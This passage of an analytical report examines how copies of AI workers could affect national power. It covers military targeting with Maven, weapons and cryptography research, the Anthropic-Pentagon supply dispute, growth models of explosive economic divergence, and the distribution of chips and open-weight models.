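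The hundredfold saving deserves some scepticism. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used Maven and watched one development exercise, and the study reports the match without a count of targets or errors. The exercise also lacked a real enemy trying to destroy the headquarters. Much of the saving probably came from connecting people and data, since artillery staff without Maven had no easy access to satellite data and handled requests manually. Maven in 2023 was mainly image recognition and workflow software, so the result is weak evidence of how much copies of a general AI worker would save, which could be more or less.

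Army leaders hoped that Maven would let units make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people worked separately, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to dismiss a parked tractor, but it is very little time to find out whether civilians are sheltering next to a missile launcher. If each decision took one person ten minutes, the Army would need about 167 people, still less than a tenth of the number in the Iraq cell. An army could therefore give up most of the extra speed to review targets more carefully and still need far fewer staff.

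Maven's use has grown since that experiment. In December 2025, participants in a Scarlet Dragon exercise used it to share targeting data while testing drones and defences against them, according to the Department of War. The Pentagon has decided to make it a formal programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study. In the war with Iran, Maven has helped to analyse intelligence and suggest targets for airstrikes. This wartime use shows that commanders find the system useful, but not that the targets were well chosen, because it is much harder to confirm that a building was worth hitting than that a bomb hit it.

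AI might also uncover secrets that nobody has leaked. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a model could estimate what ministers said in private from public evidence of their behaviour. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told them that enemies could find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations". A model could also rediscover a technical secret. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ hid the idea for years until others published it, but no security measure could have stopped a clever outsider from working it out.

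If a state's AI workers made military or intelligence discoveries inside a data centre, its rivals would see almost nothing from outside and might lose an advantage without knowing it. But an agency that used AI workers to infer what a foreign cabinet had decided would still have to check the inference, and often it could do so only through the spying that the inference was supposed to replace.

### Planning and logistics

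An experienced staff officer has usually spent ten or twenty years learning how plans go wrong. Copies of an AI system could draft dozens of plans overnight, check that each has enough fuel and road space, and revise them all if a bridge collapses. The work AI agents already do in offices makes this plausible, but there is much less direct evidence for military planning than for cyber operations or targeting.

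China's armed forces want such help. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* analyses documents in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asked companies to propose AI systems. The PLA wanted help with decisions ranging from national strategy to the choice of targets. Many armed forces are buying these tools, but the PLA considers them especially important because it hopes they will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

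AI could narrow a gap between two states if it finds flaws that their military planners miss. Suppose one army's planners notice 80% of the serious flaws in a plan and another's notice 60%. If both use an AI that finds half of the flaws their planners miss, the figures rise to 90% and 80%, and the gap falls from 20 points to ten. The weaker army might gain less in practice, because its officers would also be worse at recognising bad advice from the AI. A list of what an army wants to buy does not show which effect is larger.

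In logistics, the gains end when the vehicles are fully occupied. An army with 200 trucks that each carry ten tonnes once a day delivers 2,000 tonnes a day. If better schedules cut waiting time enough for each truck to make five trips every four days, deliveries rise to 2,500 tonnes a day. The extra 500 tonnes could matter a great deal in a siege. But once the trucks are moving all day, only more trucks, drivers or roads would raise deliveries much further.

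### Weapons research

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the boldest estimate of what copies could do for weapons research. The three wrote it at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and they recommend a large AI programme in the national laboratories, so they have an institutional interest in the estimate. Pruet was also the lead author of the OpenAI paper quoted above, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

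Their main example is the search for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption now in use. Six mathematicians who each earn $20,000 a month cost $1.44 million a year, and a very efficient team might produce one promising idea in that time. The Los Alamos estimate is that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. They call this "scientific strip-mining". It is worthwhile even if each attempt has only a tiny chance of success, as long as checking is cheap.

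The comparison depends heavily on the cost of the machine attempts, but the paper gives no source for it. At $300 per thousand, an attempt costs 30 cents, far less than a serious attempt at an open problem cost in 2026. In the test on Erdős problems described earlier, each AI could spend up to $300 on a single problem. The table shows how many attempts the mathematicians' salaries would buy at each price.

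| Who makes the attempt | Cost per attempt | Attempts for $1.44 million |
|---|---|---|
| Six mathematicians | $1.44 million | 1 |
| AI agents, at the Los Alamos price | $0.30 | 4.8 million |
| AI, at the Erdős test's maximum price | $300 | 4,800 |

At the higher price, AI would still be the better buy if more than one in 4,800 attempts were as good as the idea the team produces each year. The best model solved about 3% of the Erdős problems, though a widely used cipher is presumably much harder to break. The argument therefore holds even if its main number is off by a factor of a thousand, but attempts would no longer be almost free for a state with few chips.

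Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography are the closest thing to a real test. Lattice systems are codes designed to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November 2026 the company published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found, with computer-checked proofs, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than with an exponential method, so longer keys add less protection than their designers would want.

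A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in them. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems.

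The Los Alamos paper was therefore right that AI could find important new ideas in cryptography. The price is less clear, because four successful papers do not show how much the company spent on failures. The results have not yet let any state read a rival's messages. Anthropic published the attack, so every government learned of it at once. A government that had found it first could have kept it secret and tried to improve it while its rivals adopted the new systems. Such secrecy may be a concern elsewhere in cryptography. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. These had led US officials to urge a faster switch to new systems, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

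Other weapons problems suit this method less well than Generous and colleagues suggest. They also list shaped charges (explosives that focus their force to pierce armour) and new ways to detect undersea vehicles as problems whose solutions are easy to check. A simulation can reject most bad designs for a shaped charge, but engineers still have to fire the good ones. A new sensor has to work at sea, amid noise from ships and whales.

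AI has already made some of the simulations much faster. Generous and colleagues report that a neural-network weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional methods, and they treat weather as similar to the physics calculations behind modern weapons. But weather models can learn from decades of daily observations, and nuclear weapons designers have no comparable data. In materials research, AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, equal to 160 years of progress at the previous rate of about 2,500 a year. Researchers still have to make and test a compound before it can be used in armour or a stealth coating.

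Copies of AI workers may help most by combining knowledge from different fields. Generous and colleagues cite research on materials discoveries that needed ideas from different specialities. These discoveries took over 50% longer on average when the people who knew the ideas were several links apart in a chain of acquaintances. A copy that knows the literature of every speciality does not need introductions to other specialists. Even so, a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade. In November 2025, the Los Alamos researchers knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

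### Munitions, data and judgement

Copying an AI analyst does not give a state more missiles, aircrews or factories. If a force has 300 missiles and approves strikes on a thousand targets an hour, it runs out in 18 minutes. Approving strikes faster would not help, so the only remaining gain from AI would be a better choice of the 300 targets. That could be valuable, because destroying a rival's few fuel depots might do more than destroying hundreds of trucks. But a state with more missiles and slightly worse targeting could easily do more damage.

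Poor data can mislead every copy at once, so an army that parks inflatable tanks in a field may fool a thousand copies as easily as one analyst. Ordinary changes, such as a shift in the weather, can also make an AI perform worse. Soldiers using Maven noticed this in one of its algorithms and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because they knew what the images should have shown. If an army replaced most of its analysts with AI, it might eventually have nobody left with that experience.

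Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay made a broader version of this argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a cheap way to make predictions, by which they mean using available data to fill in missing information. A decision also requires judgement about what matters. A model might estimate a 70% chance that a building is an enemy headquarters, but a commander has to decide whether that justifies bombing it when there is a school next door. When one input becomes cheap, the inputs used with it become more valuable, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to raise the value of good data and human judgement. They also expect enemies to attack both, and armed forces to become more complicated as they try to protect them.

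Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before AI agents could carry out long tasks, and agents now make many small choices that once required a person. The 2025 espionage campaign still fits their account fairly well, since people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. But judgement can become more valuable while fewer people exercise it. The Army's targeting cell needed 20 people with good judgement, and most of the other 2,000 jobs disappeared.

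Commanders also have to absorb what the copies produce. Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that this "assimilation process" matters more than the technology, and Maven's history supports him. The Pentagon set up the team behind Maven in 2017, and soldiers and developers were still revising the system when Probasco's researchers observed them in 2023. At least 21 companies contributed. Progress relied on a few officers who understood combat, AI and government contracting, and such officers are probably harder to find than good image analysts. An army cannot copy them, so the number it has may limit how fast it can put its AI to use.

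### Dependence on private suppliers

Most governments cannot build leading AI models. Pruet and colleagues put US defence spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion in 2025. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies spent several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. A state whose soldiers and analysts use AI therefore depends on companies with their own policies and other customers.

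In early 2026 this led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which already used Claude on classified networks and wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Officials say the company first presented 25 pages of restrictions, which negotiators reduced to two. Anthropic would not let the military use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the arms maker Raytheon does not decide how the military uses its missiles. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to give way, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its products.

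Hegseth's comparison leaves out that a supplier can build restrictions into an AI model or withhold the next version, while a missile in a depot keeps working even if its maker later objects to a war. Anthropic's restrictions were at least public. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), procurement contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws or regulations. Disagreements over a contract can therefore become disagreements about how the country fights.

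The ban showed that the military could replace Claude in most jobs. By August, officials said nearly all military systems that had used Claude had switched to other leading models, and Maven no longer used any Anthropic tools. Officials had installed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not rely on any one language model for any part of its work.

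Mythos was harder to give up because no other model seemed to match it at finding flaws in software. The NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, kept using it despite the ban. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, but within a month it told them to wait. A government can easily switch suppliers when several models are about equally good, but it has few alternatives when one is far ahead, which is also when that model is most likely to give it an advantage over other states.

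A government can accidentally cut off its own supply of AI workers. One decision can remove every copy of a model, whereas an agency rarely loses a large part of its human staff overnight. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut them off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Some NSA analysts lost access, as did the teams that test the agency's networks. The administration lifted the restriction after two weeks.

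The courts have not settled the dispute. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in one of two related cases, finding that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. In the other case, an appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that the restrictions on Claude and the unresolved contract could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. In November, Morse expected the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

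Some commentators think China has an advantage here. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that China can put its technology companies to work for its military immediately, while the United States "has to pass a bill first". It adds that a three-month lead in models can vanish if a rival is better at using them in operations. But the Pentagon installed Gemini quickly, which suggests that the article overstates the contrast between the two countries. Chinese commanders may get new models sooner and face fewer refusals from suppliers, but they would still need officers who can use the models well, and the Chinese military's purchasing plans suggest that it is worried about this.

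## Industry and national growth

A state that wants many more missiles, ships and power stations needs a larger economy, and AI labour might provide one. It might even make growth accelerate, because a country that can manufacture workers can use part of their output to make more of them.

### Why growth might accelerate

At present a country can use its income to build more machines, but not to produce more adult workers. Suppose that, roughly as in rich countries, labour earns 70% of national income and machinery and buildings earn the rest. In standard growth models, doubling the machinery and buildings while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 23%, because there are too few people to use them. If chips and robots can do the workers' jobs, the country can double its labour as well, and output doubles. It can then invest twice as much, so growth continues instead of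 slowing to a stop.

Research can make this growth accelerate. By the measurements that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research effort eventually makes the whole economy about 25% more productive. A country that doubled its machines, AI workers and research would therefore produce about 2.5 times as much, and could more than double its investment in the next round. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating if, without better technology, doubling the inputs that a country can build raised output by more than about 60%. Growth could therefore accelerate even if shortages of land or metals meant that doubling those inputs somewhat less than doubled output.

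Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that machines that can build more machines would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research, while automating research alone might not. A country with excellent models and few factories could therefore gain less than a rival with slightly worse models and much more industry.

The cost of a digital worker also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. Even if technology never improved, they find that growth could be this fast if

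*cost of building one digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)*

where *s* is the share of income that the economy invests. An economy that invests 20% can afford about $15,000 per worker, and one that invests 40%, as some in East Asia have done, about $40,000. At the prices Erdil and Besiroglu used, chips that match the usual estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $15,000. If a digital worker needs ten times as much computing power, it costs $150,000, and even an economy that invested its whole income would barely qualify. Physical work costs more still, since an industrial robot can cost $100,000.

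Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving software, improving chip technology and producing more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements. Chip production would probably be the slowest to start, because it needs new factories.

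### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. Tom Davidson considered what would happen if growth accelerated instead, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He used the equation

*Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)*

where *Y0* is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. An economy that follows this equation always grows at a rate of *k* times its current size, so it grows twice as fast once it has doubled. The table shows two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1, with *k* at 0.01 and time in years.

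| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, at which point it no longer describes anything real. Davidson's argument requires output to double every couple of years, and he thinks that with the best possible technology it could double in weeks. A small lead would take much longer to matter. If the economies start at 1.1 and 1, the ratio is only 1.8 after 80 years but 11 after 90. Most of the divergence happens at growth rates that no country has sustained.

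The equation also assumes that each country grows on its own, but countries trade, so Davidson accepts that the trading bloc is the right unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would together form a larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

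Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. He estimates that a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take the United States to about 70% of world output. The eightfold increase applies to the ratio of American to foreign output, since a share of one quarter cannot grow eightfold. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a 73% share. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

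The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking equipment before it could produce advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss of output, negotiate trade on terms that preserve its lead, or gradually separate from its trading partners. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with over half of the total would still have over half.

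How painful such a fall would be depends on how fast the economy is already growing. An economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months, while one that grows 2.5% a year would need more than 40 years. Some countries might also lose a larger share of their output than others. Suppose the United States produced 60% of world output and fell to a third of its previous level, while the rest of the world fell only to half. The United States would then produce only as much as the rest of the world combined.

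The objection Davidson finds hardest to answer is that followers can copy technologies without having to discover them. He also considers whether outgrowing the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, so the 51 might refuse to start. Davidson replies that they might take the risk, share an ideology that holds them together, or use AI to make binding promises. A single country does not face this problem, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

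That last reply works for a single country but not for an alliance. If the United States produced half of its bloc's output and then gained further from AI, its allies could expect it to dominate them next. They would have good reason to demand their own chips and factories in return for cooperating, which would leave the bloc with several possible leaders.

Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output and made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies acting against authoritarian countries. He deliberately leaves war out of his argument, but a country that saw itself falling permanently behind might attack before the gap became too wide.

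Davidson adds that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of those resources. He also imagines a single company outgrowing the world. If it started with $1 trillion of machinery and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else owns. He expected machinery to double about once a year at first, but later judged faster doubling more plausible after a burst of progress in AI software.

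### The RAND model of a widening lead

In Davidson's equation, a lead widens only because a larger economy grows faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2026) models several ways a lead can widen. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. He leaves open whether the leader could turn its wealth into military or political control.

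The model compares a leader with a follower and tracks the gaps between them in four things: the quality of their technology, the amount of AI labour they have deployed, the hardware that runs it, and other capital such as machinery. It measures each gap as a logarithm, so that 0 means equality, 1 means a 2.7-fold lead and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead. Once an initial head start has worn off, and while hardware is plentiful, two equations govern the contest:

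*yearly change in technology gap = f × technology gap + l × deployment gap*

*yearly change in deployment gap = e × technology gap − d × deployment gap*

*f* is the technology feedback. When it is negative, the follower catches up; at −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. When it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, and Sytsma counts the run as an intelligence explosion. *l* is how much the leader learns from using AI, *e* is the extent to which better technology helps it deploy more, and *d* is how quickly the follower catches up in deployment.

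A lead can widen even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose *f* is −0.2 and *d* is 0.2, so that each gap would shrink if left alone. If *l* and *e* are both 0.3, using AI improves it so much, and better AI spreads so fast, that the lead widens anyway. If both are 0.1, the lead shrinks. The lead widens whenever *l* × *e* is greater than the product of the two catch-up rates, which is 0.04 in this example.

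A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, because it cannot deploy more AI than its chips can run. But a richer country can buy more chips, use them to earn more, and invest that income in still more chips, so the shortage may hold the follower back for longer than the leader. Slow investment in other capital delays the widening of the gap between them but does not prevent it.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run, with randomly chosen values for most of the feedbacks and starting advantages. He varied the head start from 3 to 24 months and let capital adjust either fast or slowly. The table shows the shortest and longest head starts.

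| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gap tends to close | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start makes a 100-fold income gap more common but hardly changes how often the gap closes. Many of the gaps that widen remain small. In runs that diverged without reaching 100-fold, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years, which few people would call decisive. At 100-fold, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

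An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and these runs took about ten years on average. Investment in hardware accounted for 80 of the remaining 82 runs, and learning from use accounted for the other two.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. In its strongest form, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5% of the runs with an intelligence explosion and 92.8% of those without one. Persuading other countries to keep out the leader's systems prevented it in only 0.8% and 19.3% of these runs, respectively. Acting before the gap reached fivefold improved the odds, but even early, strong denial stopped only about a quarter of the explosions.

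### What the RAND results depend on

The shares of runs depend on how Sytsma sampled the model's assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the technology feedback *f* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws assumed a self-reinforcing technology lead, which always widens in this model. About 2,500 runs had such a lead, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%). Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance could reweight the same runs and get a hundredfold gap in about 13% of them, instead of the 51% from Sytsma's draws.

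The top of that range is also doubtful. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. These assumptions imply a technology gap that widens steadily, by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies 0.5 by the size of the gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows. A 2.7-fold technology lead then reaches 100-fold in about three years, instead of about seven at a steady 0.5 a year. At the steady rate, the gap still becomes enormous if nothing interrupts it, but the follower has more than twice as long to respond.

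Catching up might also become easier as the gap widens, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that adding this effect to the model could turn endless divergence into a very large but limited gap.

The figures for denial partly depend on how strong he assumed the policy to be. Its strongest version directly lowers *f* by only 0.06, while values in the explosion runs range from 0 to 0.50, so most would remain explosive whatever the follower did. The 92.8% success rate in the other runs is based on only about 80 cases. The policy also requires the follower to have some control over the leader's supplies, so a country that makes neither advanced chips nor the equipment to produce them could not carry it out.

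Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that each additional unit of AI labour adds as much as the last. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. But the appendix covers only cases in which AI and human labour are substitutes to some degree, not those in which they are complements.

How much a country gains from adding AI labour depends heavily on how well it substitutes for human labour. If AI labour already amounts to 16 times human labour and a country adds another 10%, total effective labour rises by about 8% under Sytsma's formula when the elasticity of substitution is 2 (fairly good substitutes). When the elasticity is 0.5 (complements), the gain is about 0.6% and keeps shrinking as AI labour grows. In that case, a lead in deployed AI would bring little advantage. A lead in technology would still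 bring a large one, but only because the model assumes that better technology raises the productivity of human and AI labour equally.

### The dispute over explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They examine nine objections and find none decisive. Regulation, for instance, would have to be global and last for decades to prevent this growth, although a single country that restricted AI could still fall behind its rivals. Energy does not look like an early limit for the world as a whole, since human energy use is only about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

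They take slow automation more seriously. If automating everything raised output ten-thousandfold but took 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year, far above today's rates but well short of explosive. They argue that automation is unlikely to take that long. Even if AI took over only 90% of tasks and the rest remained severe bottlenecks, their formula gives a 32-fold rise in output, or about 41% a year if spread over ten years.

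Most of this gain comes from moving the displaced workers and machines into the remaining tenth of tasks, which then get ten times as many resources. Without that move, the same formula gives only a threefold rise. An office worker can probably learn to care for elderly people or rewire houses, but an economy would struggle to retrain most of its workforce within ten years.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make the most detailed later case for slow growth, based on bottlenecks they call "weak links". About two thirds of American income goes to labour. They calculate that output would rise by only 18% if AI did half of that work with infinite productivity. This assumes that displaced workers don't move into the remaining human jobs. If they all did, the same model would give an increase of about 48%, a substantial but one-time gain.

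Jones and Tonetti used the history of automation to estimate how fast it might proceed. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth. Even so, automation has not made growth explode. If AI continues this pattern, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

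These estimates depend on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks each industry had automated, a step they themselves called "heroic". Halving ChatGPT's figures cuts the minimum advantage of machines over people in the business sector from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a very different result. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and the extra output pays for more research everywhere. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The two teams therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

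AI research already looks like a break with the past, judging by the rapid rise in the share of it that Claude leads at Anthropic. American factories show no similar change, and their productivity fell slightly over the past year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. This is a good reason not to judge an economy by its fastest-improving part, but AI agents might take over most of their users' work, which those computers could not do.

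Even AI research could slow down if people remained essential to it, or if copies did not become cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let AI do more kinds of research from improvements that make each copy cheaper to run. Acceleration requires both kinds of improvement; without cheaper copies, the number of AI researchers stays fixed.

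Whether physical work permanently limits growth depends on how hard it is to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that with unlimited computing power, people keep a lasting role only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. With limited computing power, it is enough for such a task to be expensive to automate. Every country's computing power is limited, so expensive robots could hold back growth for a long time even if they work.

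Other critics doubt the growth models themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that small changes in the models' assumptions can make the difference between ordinary and infinite growth. It also argues that people can consume only so much of any one thing. However much a pizzeria improves, its customers will eventually want hamburgers. This argument is stronger for living standards than for power, because a government that wanted warships, satellites and data centres would take much longer to reach its limit, and could tax or borrow to pay for them.

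The value of a head start depends heavily on how much AI raises growth, which is disputed. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and one benefits from AI two years before the other. If AI raises its growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, its economy will be 1% larger than its rival's after those two years. If AI raises its growth to 30%, its economy will be 62% larger. Even at 30%, the leader would take about 19 years to become a hundred times larger, and it would have to keep its rival from automating throughout.

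## How far rivals can keep up

A leading state would struggle to keep its rival from automating for nearly two decades, because any other state that obtained the model's weights could also run a million copies. This is the main difficulty with the fourth premise, that states have unequal amounts of AI labour and that the inequality lasts.

A state that downloads or steals a model still has to buy, rent or build the chips to run it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At half a byte per weight, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. But an H100 chip holds about 80 gigabytes, so a state would need 18 of them just to load the model once. At 01.me's rate of 15 agents for every eight chips, a million copies would need more than 500,000 chips.

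### Who has the chips

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If both countries ran equally good models on all their chips, the United States would have about seven times as many AI workers as China. A 10% share of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would be 1.6 million, slightly less than OpenAI alone was using.

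These shares show where the chips are, which is only a rough guide to who can use them. Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries, and American data centres serve customers worldwide. Analysts also tend to count chips by arithmetic speed. Bogaart and colleagues note that performance in running models can improve much more than that speed suggests, so the usual count may understate the lead of a country with the newest chips.

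Five American companies use a large part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used 38% of the chips then running. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI.

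China is better placed in electricity. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that China has more than twice America's generating capacity and is adding to it fifteen times as fast. Plentiful power helps a country that has to use inefficient chips. 01.me estimates that ten million agents draw about 6.5 gigawatts. They would draw nearly 20 gigawatts on chips a third as efficient, and China could supply that more easily than the United States. But spare electricity can't replace missing chips, so this advantage will matter most if China learns to make good chips in large numbers.

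Access to current chip production matters more than the chips a country already has, because the world's stock of AI compute is growing fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old by December. At that rate, a country that started the year with 10% of the stock and added nothing would end it with 3.3%, while a country that started with nothing and bought half of the year's new chips would end it with a third.

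### Turning civilian chips to national use

A country with most of the world's chips could still be slow to use them in a crisis, so Pruet and colleagues proposed measuring both National Inference Compute (the rate of output) and Compute Mobilization Latency (the delay). They did not estimate either for any country.

An invented example shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose State A can produce 100 trillion tokens a day, but its government controls only 2% of that capacity and needs 90 days to obtain the rest. State B can produce 20 trillion a day, and its government can use all of it after two days. Thirty days into a crisis, B's government has received 560 trillion tokens of work and A's has received 60 trillion. A's total does not overtake B's until about day 110, by which time the crisis may be over.

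The United States has some of State A's problems. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and much of the rest runs Google's own products, such as the systems that choose what to show each user. A government that wanted those chips might have to deal with the company that owns them, the AI developer that rents them and the customers who depend on the service. Interrupting advertising would do the country little harm, but interrupting a hospital's software could endanger patients. Secret work would also need secure networks and vetted staff.

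A buyer can rent large amounts of compute if the owner is willing. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. A government with a similar budget and contracts signed in advance could probably shorten its delay greatly.

The Modern War Institute article points out that ships, aircraft and forward bases may lose their connection to data centres when an enemy jams communications, so they need models that run on their own hardware. A navy could therefore have very few AI workers at sea even if its country had more data centres than any other.

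### Open-weight models and the measured lag

An open-weight model gives any state with enough chips a minimum level of AI labour. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far that minimum lags behind the best models on sale. He compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

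The lag of open models grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. An average over time is therefore more informative than the lag on any one day, and Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months. The difference in ability was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are further behind in cyber operations. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested two earlier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured gap probably also depends on whether the test questions are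 public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a longer lag on those with private questions, perhaps because developers train their models, knowingly or not, on public questions.

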